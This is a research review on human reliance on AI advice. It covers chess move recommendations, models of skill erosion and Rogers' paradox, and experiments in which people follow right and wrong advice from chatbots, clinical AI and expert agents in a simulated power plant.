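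In simulations of 100,000 positions at each of five ratings, a single value-aware move raised the win rate of weak players (rated 800) by over two percentage points more than Stockfish's move did, and that of strong players (rated 2400) by around 0.3 points more. This comparison is biased towards the value-aware moves, because the model that chose them also played out the rest of each game. When players received help more often, Stockfish's moves became better once the AI was choosing more than half of the moves for players rated 800, or 5% of the moves for players rated 2400. That fits the theory, since an expert's move makes more sense when an expert will also choose many of the later ones.

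Narayanan and colleagues then tested 20 players from chess clubs over 600 games. Each game started just after a human, Stockfish or value-aware move, and the player finished it against a computer opponent of similar strength. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after value-aware moves than after human or Stockfish moves, by more than 35 percentage points in the weakest group. Players rated above 2000 did equally well after value-aware and Stockfish moves, although the model had predicted a gap of at least 20 points.

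The experiment supports the theory's main prediction with real players, that the objectively best move can lead to worse results when the person has to continue alone. But the large gains are weak evidence about ordinary games, because the researchers used only positions where they expected a value-aware move to help by at least 20 points. The result for players below 2000 also comes from only 13 people. And because the recommended move was already on the board, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have followed it. A separate chess experiment did address that question, by comparing suggested moves with signals that only call for attention.

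### Fewer errors now, more errors later

Copying an expert's move that is easy to follow up may help a player win the current game, but the player may not learn to handle harder positions. Copying can therefore reduce errors during training and increase them afterwards.

Suppose two beginners each make 100 decisions in training. One copies an expert agent and gets 5 wrong, while the other practises alone and gets 30 wrong, so copying saves 25 errors. Suppose also that once the agent is removed, the copier gets 40% of decisions wrong and the other beginner 25%. The copier now makes 0.15 more errors per decision, which cancels out the saving after 25 ÷ 0.15, or about 167, unaided decisions and makes copying worse overall from then on.

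This break-even point depends heavily on whether the gap lasts. If the copier steadily catches up over 200 unaided decisions, the gap averages 7.5 percentage points and adds 15 errors, so the copier's total never exceeds the other person's. The break-even point also depends on how often people have to work alone. If the agent is available for nine in ten later decisions, and both people copy it whenever they can, breaking even takes about 1,670 decisions. Errors may also not be equally serious. Avoiding mistakes in a simulator is worth little because they harm nobody, but a trainee's mistakes with real patients might matter more than a larger number of small errors later.

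The speed of relearning also matters in models of whole populations. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), a population that relies on AI returns to independent work only if a lone person who gives up the AI can regain enough skill before switching back to it. This depends on how quickly people relearn their skills, not on how quickly they lost them.

The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties, described earlier, could explain why the person who practises ends up better. That person has to work out what went wrong after each error, whereas someone who copies a perfect sequence of actions may never find out which steps mattered. Fan notes that people can learn a lot even while their performance in practice hardly improves.

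However, people don't automatically learn from their errors. A beginner who can't work out what went wrong may repeat the mistake. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds of revision were about three times as high with AI feedback that told students what to change as with purely reflective prompts. This result concerns revision, not lasting skill, but it suggests that novices sometimes need direct help before they can benefit from effort. The theory therefore supports practice with useful feedback rather than leaving people to fail.

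Copying could also lower performance while the AI is still available. In a second model by Aouad and colleagues, people gain skill through effort and gradually lose it without practice. A more helpful AI never lowers output at a given skill level, but people put in less effort, so more of them end up at low skill levels. Average output can then fall in the long run, even if the AI is completely reliable. This happens only if skills fade quickly and learning is more sensitive to effort than output is to AI help. The problem is unlikely if skills hardly fade, as with some basic abilities. In the version with two skill levels, output eventually rises again as the AI improves enough to make up for the lost skill.

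### When many people copy the same source

Copying can make sense for each person without making the group better off. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a model of a changing world, where people either find out for themselves what works or copy someone else. Copying takes less effort, but the copied behaviour may be out of date.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applies the same reasoning to people who ask an AI. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it takes away 0.3, so people who find out for themselves always end up with 0.7. While the AI is right more than 70% of the time, people who ask it do better on average, so more people ask. Fewer people then discover anything new, and the AI, which learns from what people write, becomes less accurate. The shift stops when the AI is right exactly 70% of the time. Everyone then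 averages 0.7, as they did before the AI existed, a result called Rogers' paradox. In this version, copying increases errors, since everyone used to be right, but the saved effort makes up for it.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 agents in a world with a 1% chance of changing at each step. The agents could learn alone, which carried a penalty and often failed, or learn without penalty from another agent or from an AI that matched the population's average knowledge. Average success stayed at 0.58 on the paper's scale, the same as when everyone learned alone. Making the AI unavailable whenever agents would do better alone reduced reliance on it but left the average unchanged. Average success rose when agents looked at the AI's answer first and then learned for themselves if it was wrong.

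Collins and colleagues also tried a version in which each use of the AI cut an agent's own chance of learning successfully by a tenth. Average success then fell below the level agents reached by checking the AI without this loss. When agents could also learn from other people, which carried a larger penalty in the model but didn't weaken their own learning, they moved away from the AI and kept average success high.

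The paradox depends on the AI knowing only what people have already found out. When Collins and colleagues let the AI learn about the world directly, with little effort and a high success rate, the population did substantially better. A chess engine that improves by playing against itself is closer to this case. The rules of chess also don't change, so copies of its moves don't go out of date. The simulation *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) also avoided the paradox, by offering several AI systems and matching each learner to a suitable source.

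Another key assumption is that finding things out for oneself lowers everyone's payoff by the same amount. When Le let that amount vary between people from 0 to 0.6, with the same average of 0.3, the average payoff rose from 0.70 without the AI to 0.84 with it. The people who gained were those whose payoff fell most when they learned for themselves. Easy checking helped even when the amount was the same for everyone. If people could check an answer at a loss of 0.05 and find the right one themselves when it was wrong, the average payoff was 0.93. These results come from equations and simulations, and Le did not test them on real users.

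People may also copy an AI because they see others doing it. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, used an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules. Its 400 agents repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They weighed the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option, with some randomness, and updated their beliefs about the AI as they went. Only verifying showed them how good an answer was, while unverified use gave them an overly favourable impression.

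Letting the agents learn from each other's experiences brought their levels of trust closer together but barely affected over-reliance. Over-reliance rose when neighbours' unverified use of the AI made agents more inclined to do the same. With a weak AI and hard tasks, raising this social pressure from zero to its highest setting cut verification from 29% of choices to 0.2% and increased the over-reliance score from 0.30 to 0.52. This score uses the looser definition of over-reliance, which counts all wrong or partly wrong answers that agents accepted without verifying.

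The direction of this result follows largely from the assumption that seeing others skip checks makes skipping them more appealing. In the simulation, the effect can be large enough to make checking almost disappear, even though the AI and the agents' abilities stay the same. In a further test at moderate social pressure, 4% of choices were verifications. Making checks easier raised this to only 12%, while letting agents see their neighbours verify raised it to 100%. But Biswas gave visible checking more than three times as much influence as visible unverified use, and weaker settings only partly restored checking. The size of the real effect would depend on how strongly people respond to their colleagues, which Biswas assumed rather than measured.

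## Experiments on single decisions: how often people follow right and wrong advice

Models of advice need an assumption about how readily people follow it, which experiments can measure. Researchers usually choose in advance which answers the adviser will get wrong. The most informative experiments also include a baseline group that gets no advice.

### A chatbot that is secretly wrong half the time

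Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven short reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people in three experiments, which produced 9,593 trials. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o and then type in any answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

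In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people opened it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

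The second rate overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were most likely to reach by themselves. Shaw and Nave did not record first answers, but people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted the chatbot would have done about as well alone, roughly 54 in every 100 would have been wrong anyway, and the wrong advice misled about another 25.

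Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", and they count every wrong answer that people followed as an instance of it. Across all three experiments, people who had opened the chat and received a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. They gave the right answer instead 19.7% of the time, and a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. In some of the cases where people adopted the chatbot's wrong answer, they may have thought hard about the puzzle and made the same mistake themselves, so the 73.2% may overstate how often people adopted answers uncritically.

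On average, the chatbot in the first experiment helped slightly. When half of its advice was right, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those working alone. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14. Assuming people responded to the advice in the same way, the chatbot would have lowered overall accuracy only if it had been right less than about 36% of the time. This break-even point is low because most people get the puzzles wrong on their own.

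People also made many errors by not asking the chatbot. When it had the right answer, people with access to it still got 29% of the puzzles wrong. Rejecting its answer can account for only about four of those percentage points. The other 25 or so came from puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, about twice as much as it raised their accuracy. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to.

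### Time limits, payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, people with the time limit were right 32.6% of the time and people without it 46.9%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%). Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy by eight or nine percentage points whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

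Time pressure therefore made people less accurate but did not clearly make them more open to influence. It mainly affected how they answered when they rejected wrong advice. In the analysis of all three experiments, people with a time limit rejected wrong advice and found the right answer 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but made a different mistake 13.8% of the time.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether paying for right answers would make people more careful. For each right answer, 238 of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without payments or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

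Despite this apparent improvement in judgement, wrong advice reduced the paid group's accuracy at least as much as the unpaid group's. On the one puzzle without the chatbot, the paid group was right 64.2% of the time and the unpaid group 42.4%. With wrong advice, these figures fell to 45.5% and 30.7%, a loss of about 19 points for the paid group and 12 for the unpaid group. The paid group lost more because it had more right answers to lose. The chatbot was wrong half the time, and counting right and wrong advice together, the paid group was right 63.3% of the time with it, no better than without it, while the unpaid group improved from 42.4% to 49.6%. These comparisons are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

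The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it can't separate their effects. Feedback may have helped by revealing how unreliable the chatbot was, but people don't always learn this from the evidence they see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that classified some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as not, although all were equally sensitive. The physicians could see this from the results of the treatments they gave, but they struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. Shaw and Nave's participants had an easier task because they received feedback showing directly when an answer was wrong.

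### Other tasks for members of the public

Mistakes in the puzzles harmed nobody. In an earlier experiment, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, gave participants a financial incentive and let their decisions affect other people. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. Both they and third parties often ended up worse off. This is stronger evidence of over-reliance than following a wrong answer to a puzzle, because people gave up a judgement they had already formed. It also suggests that a financial incentive is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

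Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half AI-generated, and asked them to tell which were which. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, that was right half the time. When there are only two possible answers, such guidance is no better than a coin toss, and the best strategy is to ignore it. A chatbot with the same accuracy was worth consulting on the reasoning puzzles because most people did worse alone.

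Among people who received AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people made no difference among those who received human guidance. Pearson and colleagues conclude that AI guidance may be uniquely placed to bias people. The support for this is indirect, because they could not assign attitudes at random and they compared attitudes towards AI in one group with trust in people in the other.

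People seem to follow AI advice much less often when they have to commit to an answer first. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, an AI always recommended whichever of two options the participant had not chosen. Participants switched on 24.2% of the trials where their first answer was right and 26.3% of those where it was wrong, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. When the researchers presented the AI as socially intelligent, both rates rose, to 32.3% and 39.4%. Following the AI was a poor strategy because participants' first answers were right 64% of the time, which left the AI right only 36% of the time.

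Ordinary adults can follow wrong advice anywhere from about 24% to 80% of the time. The 80% figure comes from people who chose to ask for advice and hadn't already committed to an answer. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with open access to ChatGPT accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, used a better adviser, which was right 80% of the time. Its wrong verdicts on praise for students added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the online recruits'. On the responses the AI judged correctly, its verdicts helped less, lowering the error rate from 25% to 21% for the tutors and from 22% to 13% for the recruits.

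The AI's verdicts were right four times as often as they were wrong, so both groups still became slightly more accurate overall. The tutors' accuracy rose from 69.6% to 70.3% and the recruits' from 71.4% to 74.2%. Copying every verdict would have given 80%. On these figures, the AI had to be right about 76% of the time to help the tutors, roughly twice the accuracy it needed to help with the reasoning puzzles.

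The experiment is weak evidence about how expertise affects reliance, although Chen and colleagues interpret the results as novices relying too much on the AI and experts too little. The tutors, whose average age was 22, did no better than the recruits when both worked without the AI, so their scepticism did not reflect greater skill at this task.

### Teachers, doctors and radiologists

Teachers with long experience also leave errors in place. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the work's five parts as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. For some teachers it was 8, so the existing grade was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the existing grade was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher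 that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI, and asked what grade the work deserved.

When the existing grade was too harsh, the teachers missed the fair grade by an average of 1.39 points if they believed a colleague had set it and 1.59 points if they believed an AI had, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the human label. When the existing grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

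A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have missed by 3 points. Teachers' average error was about half that, whichever label they saw. It was larger for lenient grades, at about 1.9 points when the grade was labeled a colleague's and 1.8 when it was labeled an AI's. Most of this error probably came from teachers staying close to any existing grade, with deference to AI adding a smaller amount in one of the two situations.

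In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the difference between harsh and lenient grades by saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". A statistical analysis in the paper links 73% of the effect to teachers' views of the grader's ability, but Goulas and colleagues asked for those views after the teachers had graded the work. Teachers also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more competent.

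The effect of the AI label was largest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but these differences are uncertain. No teacher saw a correct suggested grade or graded without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether AI advice would help or harm their grading overall.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem for doctors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given the recommendations unaltered, and the other half were given versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants consulted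 the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. The 76.1% covers all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed-advice group was right in about 62% of the cases with errors, a drop of nearly 29 points. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial shows how much harm errors in the advice can do, but not whether doctors would do better without it.

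A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has the same limitation. In it, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All of them received the flawed recommendations, and half also saw cues about how reliable the recommendations were. The trial therefore measures how much the cues helped, but not how much damage the errors did.

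An older experiment, from 2023, found even larger effects among radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, at 82.3% and 45.5%.

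The table below compares the experiments that report errors separately for right and wrong advice. For the judgements of praise, the last column gives errors first on the cases the AI would have got right, then on those it would have got wrong.

| Task and people | Adviser right | Errors with right advice | Errors with wrong advice | Errors with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles, 359 people (first experiment) | About 50% | 29% | 69% | 54% |
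| Judging praise, 47 tutors | 80% | 21% | 66% | 25%, 52% |
| Judging praise, 48 online recruits | 80% | 13% | 76% | 22%, 54% |
| Mammograms, least experienced radiologists | 70%, after ten right suggestions | 20% | 80% | Not measured |
| Mammograms, most experienced radiologists | 70%, after ten right suggestions | 18% | 55% | Not measured |

Error rates with wrong advice are high in every row, but the two tasks with a no-advice group show that people would have made many of the same errors without it. The mammogram figures have no such baseline. If the cases with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, some of the errors were due to that difficulty and not to the suggestions.

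### When the errors are the AI's own

In the experiments in the table, researchers either planted the wrong advice or controlled how much of it people saw. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, instead used the mistakes GPT-4 itself made on 20 published cases. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the cases in their own words from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats.

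In the simplest format, GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation and was right in 75% of cases. The radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 81% to 90% of the cases it got right, depending on whether its accompanying text was also accurate, and in 25% to 31% of the cases it got wrong. They were much better at telling good advice from bad than the people solving puzzles. This may be because specialists can recognise some of the mistakes a model makes naturally, whereas experimenters who plant errors usually choose plausible ones.

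The format of the advice made a large difference. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses, the radiologists gave its first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong. Radiologists shown the single diagnosis were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that could be chance, while those shown the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group, so even the radiologists given the most helpful format would have made fewer errors by copying it.

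Frequent switching can also be almost entirely beneficial. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these (79%). When they switched, their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time.

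Across all 1,300 diagnoses, the clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's recommendation and lost 46 right answers, for a net gain of 26 percentage points. Most of the lost answers did not result from copying, since in 33 of the 46 the clinician's first answer had matched the AI's and the clinician changed it anyway. The clinicians' switch rate was close to the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers, but the clinicians improved greatly because the AI was usually right when its answer differed from theirs.

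### Rejecting right advice

The AI in the same ear study was accurate, and when clinicians rejected its diagnosis, their final answer was right only 32% of the time. Professors of otology, the most senior group, accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis, so they would probably have done better to accept it more often.

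*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that analysed right and wrong advice separately. Wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but experts and more self-confident people were less susceptible to it. This is compatible with the behaviour of the ear specialists. Someone who is generally reluctant to take advice will reject more bad advice but also more good advice, and which effect is larger depends on how good the adviser is.

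The clinicians in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, often made both kinds of error. They accepted 50% of wrong recommendations, and 16% of right ones were counted as rejected, a category that included some unrecorded decisions. Just over half of the recommendations were wrong, so a clinician who rejected all of them would have made slightly fewer errors than one who accepted them all. A general warning to trust AI less would have been reasonable in that experiment but harmful in the ear study.

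### Following the advice that fits

People may also accept or reject advice because of what it recommends. The Greek teachers, for example, were willing to let a harsh AI grade stand, but not a lenient one. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants. People overrode algorithmic advice when other evidence contradicted it, which counts against a general tendency to defer to machines. But they followed it more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, a pattern the paper calls selective adherence.

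Selective adherence would not show up in an overall rate of following advice. If officials follow 70% of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate people from one ethnic group for fraud, and 30% of those about another equally large group, the overall rate is 50%. The algorithm may be equally accurate for both groups, in which case the harm comes from how the officials use its advice. However, selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more alert to the risk.

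Experience with AI may affect reliance in a less straightforward way than trust or seniority. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was most common among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This could help explain why some studies find too much reliance and others too little, since their participants may differ in how much they know about AI. But people who know more about AI also differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not teach anyone about it, so it can't show that teaching people would change their reliance in the same way. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on AI, and flawed advice still lowered their accuracy.

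### What makes the rates high

Planted errors make wrong advice far more common than it would be from a good adviser. This inflates the harm more than the rate at which people follow wrong advice. If Shaw and Nave's chatbot had been right 95% of the time, and people had used it as they did in the first experiment, their error rate would have been 31%, compared with 54% without it. Only about 3 of those 31 percentage points would have come from puzzles with wrong advice. People would also have had fewer chances to notice that the chatbot made mistakes, so they might have followed its wrong answers even more often than 80% of the time.

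The order of the advice can also raise the rate at which people follow wrong advice. The radiologists reading mammograms saw ten right suggestions before the first wrong one, Chen and colleagues made the AI right on the first five tasks, and the nurses received their first wrong recommendation in the fifth case. The early right advice reassures people just before the errors begin. A real adviser with a good record would also reassure people, but one that was wrong as often as those in these experiments would usually make its first mistake sooner.

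Low stakes probably affect the results too. The teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and even 20 cents per answer, combined with feedback, doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants overrode wrong advice. Doctors who diagnose written cases can't harm a patient, but they also can't examine one or order another test, either of which might expose the AI's mistake in practice. But a busy clinic leaves less time for checking than most experiments do, so the rates in real use could be higher or lower than in the laboratory.

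Many participants also lacked the knowledge to catch the errors. Someone who can't tell a synthetic face from a real one has little basis for rejecting an adviser's opinion, and most people get the reasoning puzzles wrong on their own. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the results, because the teachers had a checklist that revealed the right grade and they still left much of the error uncorrected. But following wrong advice on a task one can't do is a different problem from abandoning a sound professional judgement, and experiments that don't record participants' first answers can't distinguish the two.

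These experiments tell us little about whether using an AI makes people better or worse at the task itself. Vinas and colleagues studied learning, but only whether physicians could learn from feedback that the AI's classification was wrong. Shaw and Nave cite a study of endoscopists whose unaided performance declined after they had used AI. In their own later experiments, however, the single puzzle without the chatbot came at a random point and served as a baseline. There was no separate assessment phase, so the results don't show what participants learned from the chatbot. The puzzles were also independent, so copying a wrong answer to one didn't put a person at a disadvantage on the next, whereas a mistake in a chess game or a power plant can affect the situation the person faces afterwards.

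## Experiments in which people follow an expert agent move by move

When each move affects the next, good advice can lead to worse decisions later, and people can learn how the task works from a mistake. Researchers have looked for these effects in a simulated nuclear power plant, in chess and in a naval war game.

### Running a power plant with an expert at hand

Marco Matarese and colleagues recruited 55 people for the power-plant experiment in *Let people fail!*. Twenty-two could consult a computer that answered aloud, 22 could consult a childlike humanoid robot called iCub that sat beside them, and 11 taught themselves. Everyone had 30 minutes to practise and 10 minutes to run the plant as well as they could, then took a test of what they had understood. The researchers did not tell participants the goals, which were to produce as much energy as possible and keep the plant stable.

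The simulation tracked the reactor core's temperature and pressure, the water in the steam generator, the reactor's power and the positions of four kinds of rods. Fission started only under certain conditions. After that, lowering one kind of rod sped it up, which produced more electricity but also heated the core and used water faster. A choice that raised output could therefore cause trouble several steps later. The simulation restarted when the plant was damaged beyond repair. This event, called an anomaly in the paper, is the study's closest equivalent to an error count.

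The agent was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state of the plant that ends in one recommended action. The researchers trained it by trial and error to produce energy without causing damage, and it performed optimally in the simulation. It could not operate the controls and gave advice only when a participant asked.

When participants asked the agent why it recommended an action, it gave one of the conditions its decision tree had checked. For example, it might recommend adding water because the level in the steam generator was at or below 25. Some participants heard "classical" explanations, which gave the most important condition the agent had not yet mentioned. The others heard "adaptive" explanations, which gave the condition that separated the agent's choice from the one it expected the participant to make. This split the computer and robot groups into four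 assisted groups of only about 11 people each.

### How often people followed the agent

Follow-AI moves, in which a person replaces their own choice with the agent's, were the most common type in all four assisted groups. Participants who disagreed with the agent therefore switched to its choice more often than not.

The computer and the robot were about equally persuasive when participants asked only what to do. When they also asked why and heard an adaptive explanation, they followed the robot on 65% of moves and the computer on 47%. These percentages include moves where the participant already agreed with the agent, so the switch rates, which count only disagreements, were at least as high. Switching this often would have led to many errors with the chatbot in the reasoning-puzzle experiments, which was wrong half the time, but the power-plant agent was so good that following it was nearly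 always the better move.

The comparison is weak evidence that a robot persuades people more than a computer does. The gap of 18 percentage points is about twice its standard error, so the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 37 points. It was also the only significant difference among several comparisons of this kind. The two groups differed in more than the agent they consulted, because the computer group took part in Paderborn, Germany, and the robot group in Genoa, Italy.

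With the computer, people who heard adaptive explanations decided faster than people who heard classical ones, and so made more moves in the 30 minutes, but they did not understand the plant any better at the end. With the robot, the type of explanation made no difference to speed. Better-targeted explanations can therefore make people act faster without teaching them more, though groups of 11 are too small to rule out a modest gain in learning.

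### Did following prevent errors?

During training, participants who more often rejected the agent's advice and kept their own choice caused more anomalies, whichever agent they had. Those who more often followed the agent caused fewer anomalies, but only in the robot group. Matarese and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because the robot was more persuasive.

Novices unsurprisingly do worse when they overrule an expert, but these correlations can't show how many errors following prevented, because participants chose for themselves when to follow. The researchers also calculated each type of move as a share of all moves, which mixes willingness to follow with skill. Suppose two people each follow the agent in half of their disagreements with it. The first understands the plant fairly well and disagrees on 40% of moves, so 20% of their moves are follow-self. The second understands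 it poorly and disagrees on 80%, so 40% are follow-self. The second person will probably damage the plant more often, and stubbornness will seem to be the cause, although both were equally willing to take advice.

The same problem could hide a real reduction in errors from following the AI. The second person also has twice as many follow-AI moves as the first, so poor understanding raises both the share of follow-AI moves and the number of anomalies. This might be why no such relationship appeared in the computer group.

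Participants with a larger share of equal moves, where they and the agent had independently chosen the same action, damaged the plant less often in the assessment phase and kept it producing energy for more steps. This held for both the computer and the robot. Matarese and colleagues conclude that people did well when they had learned from the agent's choices and explanations. Some people may instead have understood the plant quickly for other reasons, and so both agreed with the agent and performed well later. Under either explanation, the result isn't evidence that copying helped, because the person had no need to copy on an equal move.

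In the robot group, people with a stronger sense of agency, roughly the feeling of being in control of one's own actions, produced less energy in the assessment phase (a correlation of −0.46). Matarese and colleagues speculated from this that acting automatically was an advantage. But these people also caused fewer anomalies (−0.45), so they may have run the plant more cautiously. With 22 people and several personality measures, some correlations of this size could also arise by chance.

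### People who taught themselves

The researchers had expected the assisted participants to learn more than the self-taught ones, but the self-taught did better on the final test than most of the assisted groups. In training, the self-taught made more moves and caused more anomalies, but they also produced more energy than any assisted group. In the assessment phase, the self-taught and assisted groups did not differ significantly in how well they ran the plant.

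The self-taught group's advantage came from the test questions that described a particular state of the plant and asked about the causes and effects of a given action. The groups did not differ significantly on the other parts of the test, such as the goals of the task. Assisted participants might therefore have learned a routine that kept the plant running without learning what would happen if the plant left its usual course. That would explain why the groups performed similarly in the assessment phase but not on the test. However, the study had only 11 self-taught people and participants' behaviour varied a lot, so it could easily have missed a real difference in performance.

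Matarese and colleagues interpret anomalies in training as a sign of exploration. They think self-taught participants felt free to experiment because no expert was there to see them fail, while assisted participants asked many questions and followed the answers uncritically. They add that more research would be needed to show that automation bias was involved.

A simpler explanation is that the self-taught participants had more practice. They didn't have to wait for an agent to speak, and they moved faster than assisted participants even on steps where no one asked the agent a question. Making more moves gave them more chances to see what each action did and to damage the plant, so their higher anomaly count doesn't show that they were more error-prone or more adventurous. Each anomaly also restarted the simulation, which gave them extra practice at starting the plant from scratch. Matarese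 and colleagues acknowledge that the result might change if everyone had a fixed number of steps instead of a fixed time.

The difference in countries is less of a problem here. The German participants seemed to know slightly more about nuclear power beforehand, which should have helped them on the test, yet they scored lower than the self-taught Italians. The fairest comparison is within Italy, because the self-taught and robot groups both took part in Genoa. The self-taught group scored significantly higher than people who heard the robot's adaptive explanations, but not significantly higher than those who heard its classical ones.

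Even this pattern is uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about which group the self-taught participants did not clearly beat on the test. In the results section it is the robot's classical group. In the discussion section it is the computer's adaptive group, and the explanation given is one participant whose score was far from the rest. If one person can change which comparison is significant, the study is better for raising the possibility that an expert's help reduces learning than for measuring by how much.

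A stronger test would give everyone the same number of moves and randomize when the agent was available. It could also include a group who had to wait before each move but received no advice. If this group scored as low as the assisted participants, lost practice would be the likely cause of the low scores. If it scored as high as the self-taught participants, the likely cause would be the advice itself.

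### Chess players who are shown the best move

A larger experiment studied what happens in the moves just after the advice. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 chess players from 55 countries, from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with official master titles, to compete in full games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it flagged the same kinds of moment as important but did not recommend a move (an "attention signal"). In the rest, players had no help.

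Action signals improved play on the current move more than attention signals did. But on the moves that followed, players who had been shown the answer made more mistakes and took longer to decide, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. After attention signals, players did better on both the flagged move and later ones. Players still performed better with either kind of signal than with no AI, so the later mistakes only partly offset the benefit of the revealed moves.

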